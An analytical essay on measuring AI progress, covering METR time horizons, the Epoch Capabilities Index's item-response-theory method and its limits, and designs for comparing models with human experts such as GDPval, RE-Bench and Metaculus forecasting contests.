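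METR's method worked better in mathematics. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied it to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. The resulting horizons put the models in a sensible order. Fitting a quite different curve, in which success decays exponentially with human time, gave nearly the same ranking and horizons of the same order of magnitude. But the lengths of the horizons depended on whose solving times were used and which puzzles the models had attempted, so a horizon from this collection can't be placed on METR's chart.

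Real software work is also messier than METR's tasks. This is the leading objection in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, and METR largely agrees. Its original analysis found that agents did worse on tasks with more of the complications of real work, and a later one found that they did substantially worse when people judged the result as a whole than when a program marked it. METR's *Notes* summarise a test in which the maintainers of real software projects would have rejected roughly half of the code changes by recent agents that had passed the automatic tests. Code that works gets full marks on METR's tasks, but a maintainer also has to look after it afterwards.

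Naam (2026) makes the sharpest version of this complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. OpenAI and Google have published figures on how well their models do the work their own staff assign. METR had not measured those models directly, so Naam inferred their horizons at 80% success from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. For the same models, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on September 1, the inferred horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes.

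Part of this gap is to be expected. METR has always said that its hours describe an outsider's work on tidy tasks, while an employee's 12 minutes may rest on years of knowledge about the company. Some staff requests may also be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam addresses, and these would lower the success rate at every task length and so shorten the 80% horizon. The longer horizon in Naam's comparison is also an extrapolation, at the success rate where METR's curve is least dependable. I wouldn't use the factor of 133 for anything, but the direction of the gap is hard to dispute. OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse on staff assignments than on METR's original tasks.

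Naam's other claim, that the gap between the benchmark and real work is widening, matters more for a measure of progress. If the two differed only by a fixed factor, the chart would overstate the hours but still show the right growth rate. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. However, METR found trends in other fields that resemble the one for software. Four months of data from one company can't overturn that, particularly since the work that staff hand over may get harder as the models improve. Testing each new model on the same set of messy assignments would show whether the gap is widening.

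## Indexes that link many benchmarks

METR's chart became unreliable at the top once models could finish nearly every task in the suite, and changing the suite changed the measured rate of progress. Exam boards have a similar problem because they write new questions every year but still have to compare students across years. They estimate each question's difficulty and each student's ability together. A capability index does the same for AI, with models as the students and whole benchmarks as the questions. When a benchmark saturates, harder ones measure the strongest models, and the old results stay on the same scale.

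The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Naam used to infer time horizons, works this way. Ho and colleagues developed its underlying model from item response theory, a statistical method that places test-takers' ability and test items' difficulty on one scale. The model uses no information about release dates, training compute or the time people need for a task, so any trend over time comes from the scores alone.

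### One formula for every test

The index rests on a single equation:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Epoch AI's *Methodology* defines the three quantities that the fit estimates. *C_m* is the capability of model *m*, which Epoch AI reports as the model's ECI. *D_b* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, on the same scale. *α_b* is the benchmark's slope, or how quickly scores rise as models get more capable. With σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability.

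For example, a model with an ECI of 140 has an expected score of about 73% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.1, because the expression inside σ is 0.1 × (140 − 130) = 1. On a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 150, the expression is −1 and the expected score is about 27%.

Two benchmarks can be equally difficult and still differ in what they can measure. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more ECI points to get from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so the same improvement takes about 13 points. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to its difficulty, but it saturates sooner. A shallow slope usually means a benchmark mixes easy problems with hard ones.

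### How shared models join old tests to new

Suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 130, a new one has an unknown difficulty, and both have a slope of 0.1.

| Model | Score on old benchmark | Score on new benchmark | Implied capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | Not tested | 120 |
| B | 73% | 27% | 140 |
| C | Not tested | 73% | 160 |

Model B's score on the old benchmark puts it at 140, 10 points above that benchmark's difficulty of 130. Its score on the new benchmark puts it 10 points below that benchmark's difficulty, which must therefore be 150. Model C is 10 points above the new benchmark's difficulty, at 160. A and C never took the same test, but B took both, and its results put A and C 40 points apart.

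A real index estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using the values that best fit the whole set of scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The missing scores don't matter much as long as enough models have scores on more than one benchmark to connect the benchmarks.

Some of those connections are weak, though. Epoch AI's published data for an earlier version of the ECI include scores on three mathematics tests. The first version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, which consists of school word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, which consists of competition problems. GPT-5 scored 87% on Mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath. More than 40 entries have scores on both Mock AIME and FrontierMath, but only five have scores on both GSM8K and Mock AIME. All five scored between 82% and 92%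 on GSM8K and between 1% and 7% on Mock AIME, so close to the top of one test and the bottom of the other that large differences in ability make little difference to the scores.

The other benchmarks in the index help bridge that gap. But none of the reasoning models in the table has a GSM8K score, so the table can't show whether they would do as well on the old test as their ECI implies. Developers have little reason to run a new model on a test it would almost certainly do very well on, even though the result would help show whether the scale still means the same thing.

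### Fixing the scale and choosing the tests

The predicted score depends only on the gap between capability and difficulty, multiplied by the slope. Adding 50 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Someone therefore has to choose a zero and a unit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two models have no margin of error by definition, and the margin for every other model describes the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

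Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and gives ECI scores for 264 models, all released since the start of 2023. Older models have too few benchmark scores to be included.

| Source of scores | Benchmarks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's own tests | 13 | FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond, MirrorCode |
| Outside leaderboards | 32 | ARC-AGI-2, Terminal-Bench 2.0, METR's time horizons |
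| Developers' reports | 14 | MMLU, GSM8K, WinoGrande |

The ECI now includes METR's time horizons, so agreement between the two no longer independently confirms either. Earlier evidence from Ho and colleagues is cleaner because their index used only benchmark scores. They fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of METR's time horizon on about 60% of the models, then tested it on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data.

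Before fitting the index, Epoch AI rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero. It also corrects for known errors in benchmarks. The first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% in its three easier tiers, so the highest score a model could legitimately get was 57%. After the correction, GPT-5's score of 25% counts as about 44%.

A model qualifies only if at least four of its rescaled scores are between 10% and 90%. This rule excludes models with no informative results, but it may come to exclude the most capable models too. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test, according to OpenAI. Both tests are in the index, and neither score would count towards the four.

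Very high scores also contribute less to the estimate. Epoch AI assumes that random error in a score shrinks near 0% and 100%, but the score's sensitivity to capability shrinks faster. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and a typical error of 10 percentage points in the middle of its range, a score of 50% places a model within roughly 4 ECI points, compared with roughly 14 for a score of 98%. Saturated benchmarks still help place older models, but ranking the newest ones requires a steady supply of harder benchmarks.

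### One model, several reasoning settings

Reasoning models often have several effort settings, and the earlier version of Epoch AI's ECI rated each setting separately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an ECI of 138.1 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with a reasoning budget of 32,000 tokens, and its score on Mock AIME rose from 36% to 78%. GPT-5's ECI barely changed, from 150.0 at medium effort to 149.6 at high effort.

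Epoch AI now takes a model's highest score on each benchmark across its effort settings, so a model's ECI can mix a high-effort result in mathematics with a medium-effort result in programming. This is a sensible way to estimate the most a model can do, and it avoids penalising a model whose answers to easy problems get worse with more reasoning. But it doesn't hold the inference budget fixed, so part of the rise in the index since 2024 comes from models using more computation per answer. A model with more settings also has more chances to get a high score by luck.

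Ho and colleagues also note that outside leaderboards generally don't test every model in the same scaffold. Epoch AI's own tests are more consistent, but they make up fewer than a quarter of the benchmarks. Costa cites CAISI's evaluations as an example of a stricter design, which combines item response theory with fixed scaffolds and token budgets. Applying that design to 59 benchmarks and hundreds of models would cost far more than collecting published results.

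### The frontier and its revisions

GPT-6 Astra topped the index on its release with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162 (Jaeho Lee, Epoch AI, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). By October 23, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166 and tied with Fable 5.1, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra shared first place (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). More recently, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) put the two models in its title at the top.

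Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that new results can shift a model's value even if its own benchmark scores haven't changed, because every estimate depends on all the others. Fable 5.1 rose from 164 to 166, although it was the same model. Changes in method have larger effects. OpenAI's o3 rose from about 144 in an earlier version of the index to 147 in a later one, while o1-mini stayed near 137. A comparison between two dates should use values from the same version, since the difference between versions can be as large as the gap between rival models.

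The margins of error are wider still. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5.5 Pro had an ECI of 161.3, with a 90% interval from 158.4 to 170.3. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, so that interval covers roughly ten months of progress. Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for every quantity instead of a single best fit. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) presents better-justified margins and direct comparisons between models as the main benefits. An analyst can count how often one model scores higher than another across the plausible solutions, which is more useful than checking whether their intervals overlap.

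### METR's index

METR has also started an index, the MCI, which Kinniment and colleagues include in the November 2026 update that presented METR's longer tasks. The update is narrower in subject than the ECI because it focuses on what public models can do that might speed up AI research. Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, the AECI, which adds internal benchmarks and unreleased models.

A capability index complements the time horizon because the two have different weaknesses. Measuring a time horizon requires data on how long people take to complete the tasks, which becomes very expensive to collect once tasks last for weeks. An index can work without this data, but its results are in points, which mean little to most people until someone translates them back into tasks.

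### Does one number survive the change to reasoning models?

After the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the ECI frontier rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI looked for a similar acceleration in four measures and found strong evidence of it in the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, but not in the fourth, WeirdML. The gains were concentrated in fields where answers are easy to check, so the faster rise may partly reflect a change in which abilities models were gaining.

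Meng and colleagues tested this by asking whether reasoning models had improved equally on all tasks or especially on hard ones. They began with METR's data, in which the fastest gains seemed to have moved from short tasks to long ones. For comparison, they fitted a Rasch model, which is simpler than the ECI formula because it gives every task the same slope. In the fitted model, a single ability rises over time and nothing else changes. The table gives the yearly rise in success rates, in percentage points.

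| Human time for the task | Before reasoning models | After | After, as predicted by one rising ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | About 0 | 2 |
| 1–4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31 |
| 4–15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 29 |
| 15–60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 39 |
| 1–4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 26 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 13 |

A single rising ability reproduces most of the shift, because the S-shaped curve relating ability to success is steepest in the middle. If a model's ability rises by one unit, its expected success goes from 38% to 62% on a task near its level, but only from 2% to 5% on a task far above it. As ability increases, longer tasks reach the steep part of the curve and short ones approach 100% success, so the gains appear to move towards harder work even though the models are improving evenly.

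The longest tasks still improved faster than predicted, so Meng and colleagues looked for a similar effect in LiveCodeBench, the source of their 1,055 competitive-programming problems. With each model's ability fixed by its results on the easier problems, they fitted this formula to the 350 hard ones:

log-odds of success = α_hard × ability + ease of the problem + δ × (1 if released after September 2024, otherwise 0)

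Here δ is the extra gain for later models after accounting for their overall ability, and *α_hard* is how strongly success on hard problems depends on ability. The data can't reliably separate the two, because a steeper dependence on ability would also favour the later, stronger models. Meng and colleagues therefore tried several fixed values of *α_hard*. Their best estimate was 0.83, which gave a δ of 0.74. They adopted the more cautious value of 1, which assumes that ability matters equally for hard and easier problems, and got a δ of 0.40 logits (units of log-odds). That gain corresponds to a rise from about 18% to 25% of hard problems solved.

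The effect would vanish only if *α_hard* were above about 1.22. The 95% interval for δ is 0.16 to 0.67 when the calculation allows for a different choice of problems, and 0.09 to 0.60 when it allows for a different choice of models. The interval includes zero, however, when the calculation allows for a different choice of whole model families. Leaving out OpenAI's models reduces the estimate from 0.45 to 0.15, before a small correction for bias. The extra gain also grew gradually, so September 2024 is only a convenient dividing line.

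A difference of 0.40 logits on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 is worth about 4 ECI points, or three to four months of progress at the recent pace. That is enough to change the order of closely ranked models on opposite sides of the divide, but far too little to explain the roughly 29-point rise from o1-mini to GPT-6 Astra. A single ability score therefore seems to be a reasonable summary of progress in competitive programming, but nobody has run an equally clean test for most of the other skills in the index.

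### Why agent benchmarks can't settle the question

The ECI now includes many agent benchmarks, where scaffolds changed at the same time as models. When Meng and colleagues limited the results on METR's longest tasks to a scaffold that evaluators had used in both periods, only one later model remained, and it wasn't a reasoning model. SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software-repair tasks, has the same problem, and very few of its tasks are hard. The extra gain on those hard tasks was positive but not statistically significant.

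LiveCodeBench avoids the problem because models write their solutions without a scaffold. People had also labelled its coding problems by difficulty before any of the models tried them. If the researchers had inferred difficulty from the models' results, the same scores would have been used both to define hard problems and to measure progress on them.

Few other benchmarks offer this combination. Meng and colleagues tried MathArena, which tests models on recent mathematics contests, but each contest had results for at most two models from before September 2024. The leading closed models of that period can't be run now because their developers have withdrawn them. To test the next change of paradigm, evaluators would have to save detailed results and run current models in several scaffolds before it happens.

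### More than one kind of ability

The ECI formula assigns each model a single capability value, which Ho and colleagues admit can't be strictly true. They chose it to see how well the simplest version would work, and it predicts scores quite well, explaining 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 results.

The prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI analysts nicknamed the second dimension in benchmark scores "Claudiness" because Claude models score high on it. These models tend to be good at agent tasks and weaker at vision and mathematics than their general level would suggest. In the earlier version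 of the index, the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick both had an ECI of 133.6, but Claude solved 9% of the Mock AIME mathematics problems and Llama solved 21%.

Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for some fields to show such differences. A mathematics index of 170 means a model does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general ECI of 170. Lee reports that Astra has a record mathematics score of 170 but scores 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 has 167. The general index put Astra 2 points ahead, which doesn't help someone choose a programming assistant.

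A single scale fits people even less well than it fits models. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles like ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models do the opposite, so a single number can't rank the average person against these models on both tests. To account for this, researchers extended the index in August 2026 to measure four abilities per test-taker and added nine human tiers, from average people to committees of experts. Each benchmark draws on the four abilities to a different degree, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

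The four abilities were abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agent work, and the question-answering typical of older tests. This version was much better than the single scale at predicting scores left out of the fitting. But the data covered only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, and at first repeated fits produced different sets of abilities. To get a stable answer, the researchers required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything, and they nudged each new model in a family above its predecessor. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human tiers and 18 mostly older or smaller models differently on agent work.

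The nudge is awkward because it assumes some of the improvement that the index is meant to measure. Good data can override it, but many recent models have few scores. Frontier models have almost no results on the older question-answering tests, so their estimated ability on those tests comes mainly from the nudge. Four numbers describe a model better than one, but estimating them requires about four times as much information, which evaluators aren't collecting.

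The ECI uses each benchmark's overall score, which may combine several skills, so more detailed data would help. *BenchMIRT*, a method that the American research institute Ai2 released in September 2026, analyzes benchmarks question by question to identify which abilities they measure. If it showed that half of a science test depends mostly on reading comprehension, for example, analysts could separate the two parts before linking them to other benchmarks.

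### When the link depends on the scale

Any index has to assume how a gain on one test translates into a gain on another. Costa linked MMLU to MMLU-Pro using plain percentages, log-odds and two other scales. The table gives the slope of the line he fitted on each scale, where a slope of 1 means that a gain on MMLU corresponds to an equal gain on MMLU-Pro.

| Scale for both scores | Slope from MMLU to MMLU-Pro |
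|---|---|
| Log-odds (logit) | 0.976 |
| Probit, based on the normal curve | 1.043 |
| Plain percentages | 1.312 |
| Logarithm of the percentage | 1.984 |

Suppose a model scores 80% on MMLU and 60% on MMLU-Pro, and its successor scores 90% on MMLU. The successor should score about 77% on MMLU-Pro using the log-odds slope, or about 73% using the slope for plain percentages. If it scores 77%, an analyst using log-odds will find nothing unusual, while one using plain percentages will think that progress sped up when the new test arrived.

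The ECI formula uses the log-odds scale, a natural choice for scores that must lie between 0% and 100%. The slope close to 1 is encouraging, but its 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 1.16, and with six systems Costa could reliably detect only departures from 1 of about 25% or more. MMLU-Pro also has different questions, more answer options and a greater emphasis on reasoning, so a slope of 1 would show only that those six systems improved on both tests at similar rates, not that the tests measure the same ability.

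### What linking can't repair

Faults in an index's benchmarks also affect the index. If one developer trains its models to do well on a particular test, the models will score higher on it than their other results predict, and an analyst can spot the discrepancy. If all developers train for the same popular tests, their scores rise together, and the formula treats the rise as an increase in general capability. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. The ECI may therefore understate how far behind those models are. Developers can also bias the index by choosing which results to report. Epoch AI reduces this bias by using independent leaderboards and its own test results, which include bad scores as well as good ones.

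Skills that no benchmark covers don't affect the index. Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that the organisation expects of its employees. Even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on the ECI, fell short. Mantell and Stewart describe an earlier round of 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, which had the same outcome. Conversely, highly specialised models can get a low ECI despite being excellent in their own field.

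Researchers also write tests for skills that current models are beginning to acquire, because a test that every model fails or passes is of little use. In *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis argues that this selection could have distorted the ECI and METR's time horizon in the same way. If so, the acceleration both showed in 2024 is weaker evidence than it looks. Some of the tests predate reasoning models, which limits how much this could explain, but it is hard to rule out when so many benchmarks concentrate on mathematics and code.

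Lewis objects more broadly that capability has no natural unit. Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This linearity follows from the assumption that log-odds rise linearly with capability. Someone could stretch the top of the scale, change the shape of every benchmark's curve to match, and predict the same scores.

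Measuring an advance in index points rather than hours can change how large it appears. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, the rise from GPT-2's two seconds to Claude Opus 4.5's five hours equals about 65 points, and the rise from there to Opus 4.6's twelve hours equals about 6. The second rise is about a tenth of the first in points, but it is larger in hours.

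## Comparison with human experts

An index point has no everyday meaning, so people often ask whether an AI is as good as an expert. The answer depends on how evaluators set up the comparison, and the four main designs hold different things fixed.

| Design | Example | Held fixed | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score beside a human baseline | GPQA Diamond | Questions and marking | Which people, how hard they tried, with what tools |
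| Blind grading of finished work | GDPval | Assignment, source files, the professional's product | How long the AI takes, and who grades |
| Equal time on one problem | RE-Bench | Problem, hardware, hours, scoring program | How each side divides its hours |
| Open contest | Metaculus Cup | Questions, deadlines, scoring rule | Who enters, effort, tools |

### A score beside a human baseline

In the simplest design, evaluators give people the test once and report their average beside every later model's score. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, has two such averages. In the original study, experts in the relevant field answered about 81% correctly. OpenAI later recruited experts with doctorates, who got 69.7%. The full o1 model, which OpenAI presented in September 2024, scored about 77%, between the two expert averages.

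Part of the difference arises because the creators generally kept a question in the Diamond set only if both experts who checked it had answered correctly, so those experts were bound to score well on the set. Models have since passed 90%, above either figure, but the date when AI "overtook experts" still depends on which group of experts a chart shows.

Sometimes no single person has met the human standard that AI is compared with. First Proof tests models on unseen, research-level mathematics problems. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the best model solved six of the ten problems in June 2026, while *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports six or seven. The problems came from different mathematicians' research, so a perfect human score combines the work of several people. A mathematician working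 alone, outside the relevant specialities, might well have solved fewer than six. Castelvecchi's headline was also soon out of date. By August, de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, was citing AI's solutions to important open problems in mathematics as a reason to revise his low opinion of AI forecasters.

### Blind grading of finished work

OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, tests models on work assignments, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, instead of exam questions. It has 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public, from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and completed each one, taking about seven hours per task on average.

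The model receives the same request and reference files as a human professional. Another professional in the occupation then compares the two results without knowing which came from the AI, and picks the better one or declares a tie. At the benchmark's launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

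Ties make these percentages easy to misread. If two equally good professionals tied in 20% of comparisons, each would win 40% and have a "wins or ties" score of 60%. Parity on this measure is therefore above 50%, by an amount that depends on how often graders declare ties.

GDPval's main strength for tracking progress is that the professional's product doesn't change, so a grader can compare it in the same way with the work of a plain chatbot or a large team of agents. However, the assignments arrive complete, with the files attached. Most jobs also require finding out what the client wants and noticing when a file is missing, and a high win rate gives little evidence of those skills.

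### Equal time on one problem

METR published RE-Bench in November 2024 to compare AI agents and human experts at machine-learning research. It has seven open-ended problems, such as making a training script run faster without changing its results. 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. People and agents used the same hardware. A program scored their solutions, with 0 for the starting solution and 1 for a strong reference solution.

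Whether AI agents or human experts scored higher depended on the time allowed. With a total of two hours per problem, the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, but their scores improved less with additional time.

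Each side could divide the 32 hours among several attempts and keep the best result. The human figure therefore describes the best of several experts who each had eight hours, not one expert who had all 32. The agents' work was also much cheaper than the same number of hours of human work.

RE-Bench lets evaluators track the number of hours at which people overtake the AI, which is more useful than tracking which side wins. In 2024, that crossing point was between two and eight hours. It stays meaningful however developers build the agents, provided that evaluators keep the hardware the same and search equally hard for a good way to divide each side's time. Once agents win at every duration tested, finding the crossing point requires paying experts for longer attempts.

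### Open contests

An open contest lets anyone enter with any method. The forecasting website Metaculus runs one, the Metaculus Cup, in which people and bots put probabilities on future events. On August 20, 2026, a bot called laertes led the summer Cup with 661 points to 621 for the best human, and AI held five of the top ten places, as de Neufville reported. He works with Preseen, a company that builds forecasting AI and came third in the spring Cup. The contest ended in September with AI systems in the first two places, the first time an AI had won, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

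Winning such a contest is impressive because the humans compete without restrictions. But the entrants are whoever chose to take part, and many answer only a few questions. In the spring Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots ranked 33rd of 1,130 entrants, in the top 3%, but it also ranked 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions, in the bottom half. The best human in a contest may also have been lucky, and so may the best bot, especially when developers enter many bots.

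### Forecasting as a worked case

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a forecaster, because anyone can correctly predict that the sun will rise tomorrow. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) therefore argues that forecasters can only be ranked against each other, and that the ranking becomes meaningful when it includes groups whose ability people understand, such as the general public or CIA analysts.

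Metaculus has compared AI with human forecasters since 2024. Its *FutureEval* (2026) describes three parts: a leaderboard of models that all receive the same prompt, tournaments for outside developers' bots, and human baselines that include a team of hand-picked professional forecasters.

In the spring 2026 season, ten professionals forecast 99 questions, chosen at random from the 297 that counted for the bots. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten bots for the comparison by their results on the questions that the professionals did not answer, so a bot couldn't get into the team by being lucky on the 99. For yes-or-no questions, it then took the median forecast of each team and scored the bots as follows:

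score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

The score is 100 times the natural log of the ratio of the bots' probability to the professionals', using the probability each gave to what actually happened. Suppose the professionals put 80% on an event and the bots put 70% on it. If it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(70/80), or about −13. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(30/20), or about +41. If such events happen 80% of the time, as the professionals predicted, the bots lose about 2.6 points per question on average. An average gap of 20 points is therefore very large.

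*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score in each season. The last column converts that score into the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability the professionals gave it. The conversion treats every question as yes-or-no and uses a geometric average.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability relative to professionals' |
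|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

The gap between bots and human experts can be tracked even when the way bots are built changes, because the scoring formula doesn't depend on how a forecast was made. A bot might run one prompt on one model, or search the news with several models and combine their answers, and the score still compares two probabilities for the same event. Bots can't have memorised the answers, because the events haven't happened yet. The questions change every season, but both teams get the same ones, so a harder season affects both. Forecasts are scored against what happened, so the result doesn't depend on a grader's taste.

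Factors other than AI progress can still change the gap between the teams. If a season had many questions with obvious answers, both teams would give nearly the same probabilities and the gap would shrink. The ten professionals may try harder in some seasons than in others. The pool of bots has also grown, to 173 in spring and 274 in summer, so the ten best now come from a larger field. The gap also depends heavily on which bots are included in the team. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots would have trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

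The professionals' lead over the best bots also measures whole systems, and scaffolds seem to contribute more to those systems than they used to. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which give every model the same prompt. One of these came second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, but the best came only 18th in spring 2026. Inference compute helped too, since the version with more reasoning beat the one with less in all eight pairs that Metaculus ran that spring. The professionals' lead is the better measure of what AI can do in forecasting, while the fixed-prompt leaderboard better shows how much of the change comes from the models.

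The Epoch Capabilities Index rose faster once reasoning models arrived, but the bots' forecasting score showed no clear improvement until 2026. The early seasons were noisy enough that the true gap between the bots and the professionals might have been about 15 points in all of them. The two groups weren't compared between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, so we can't tell whether the gap closed gradually or all at once.

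The latest results don't establish that the teams are equal. The professionals' lead of 0.26 points had a p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of around 6 points either way. In spring the margin of error was about 3.6 points on 99 questions, and reducing it to one point would take nearly 1,300 questions, or 13 seasons of that size. People still did slightly better in the individual rankings in the summer. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring.

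### When people and AI answer different questions

A second forecasting benchmark gave a similar result, though the comparison was less direct. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably closed the gap with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters' results date from July 2024, while new AI systems answer new questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of each set of questions.

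The linking problem also arises when human experts are the link. The superforecasters' adjusted score has not changed since 2024, but their published index fell by 4.7 points in four months because the reference point used to rescale it had shifted. A reader who followed only the index would have thought the forecasters were getting worse.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the claim of parity. Its paper *Not So Fast* argues that an AI anchored to market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, while good human forecasters can resist overreacting to news. In one case it describes, superforecasters barely changed their forecast of a Federal Reserve decision and were right. One case is weak evidence, and the company has a financial interest in the answer, but the concern about market prices is reasonable. On ForecastBench questions taken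 from prediction markets, 442 of 527 forecasters would have done better by copying the market price they were shown.

Good Judgment also reports that AI has not equalled superforecasters in its work for clients, though it acknowledges that the sample is small. It also says that Metaculus's professionals had won every quarterly contest "by a large margin", but this is no longer true of recent seasons. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters, which would be most useful if they and the AI systems answered the same questions in the same week.

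### Judgment that takes long to check

We can check a forecast within months, and a program can test a piece of code within seconds. Other skills, such as choosing a promising research direction, may take years to assess, or may never be assessed conclusively. Kinniment and colleagues included tests of judgment in METR's November update because AI research depends on such skills.

In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In a second test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

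On the first test, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These ratings are consistent with the count of zero only if the bar is lower than the standard for an evaluation that METR's staff would want to use. The ratings are more useful than the count for tracking progress, because the count would have been zero in both years.

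Both tests rely on experts to grade the answers, because no program can. METR's researchers are well placed to judge an evaluation because they would run it, but they may share blind spots and preferences about what a good one looks like. Giving human researchers the same brief and time limit would help interpret the zero result. A small batch of failures by a model would mean much less if experienced people produced a useful design only one time in ten than if they did so nine times in ten.

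The pattern matches earlier evidence from different tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. When progress was easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They did much worse on work that required strategic judgment, stealth or an understanding of an adversary.

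One explanation is that reinforcement learning needs rewards. Developers can supply millions of them in coding and mathematics, where software checks the answers, but not for choosing a research question. Forecasting complicates this explanation, because AI has nearly caught up with human experts there even though the answers arrive slowly. The difference may be that developers can train and test AI on a huge stock of past forecasting questions with known answers, but have no comparable stock of research directions with agreed scores. If so, AI is weak at work for which reliable scores are scarce, regardless of how long each score takes to obtain.

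That makes it risky to infer better judgment from a rising index or time horizon, since both are based mostly on work with checkable answers. It doesn't show that judgment has stalled, because two ratings a year apart are too few to establish a trend. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Weak points in the human side

The word "expert" covers very different people. METR's contractors have about five years of experience, GDPval's professionals have 14, and Metaculus picks forecasters for their past results. Experience is easy to document but doesn't guarantee skill, while selection by results works only in fields that measure individual results. An evaluator can avoid much of the dispute over who counts as an expert by publishing the full distribution of human scores, because a finding such as "better than the median professional and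 worse than the top tenth" remains true whatever a reader means by the word.

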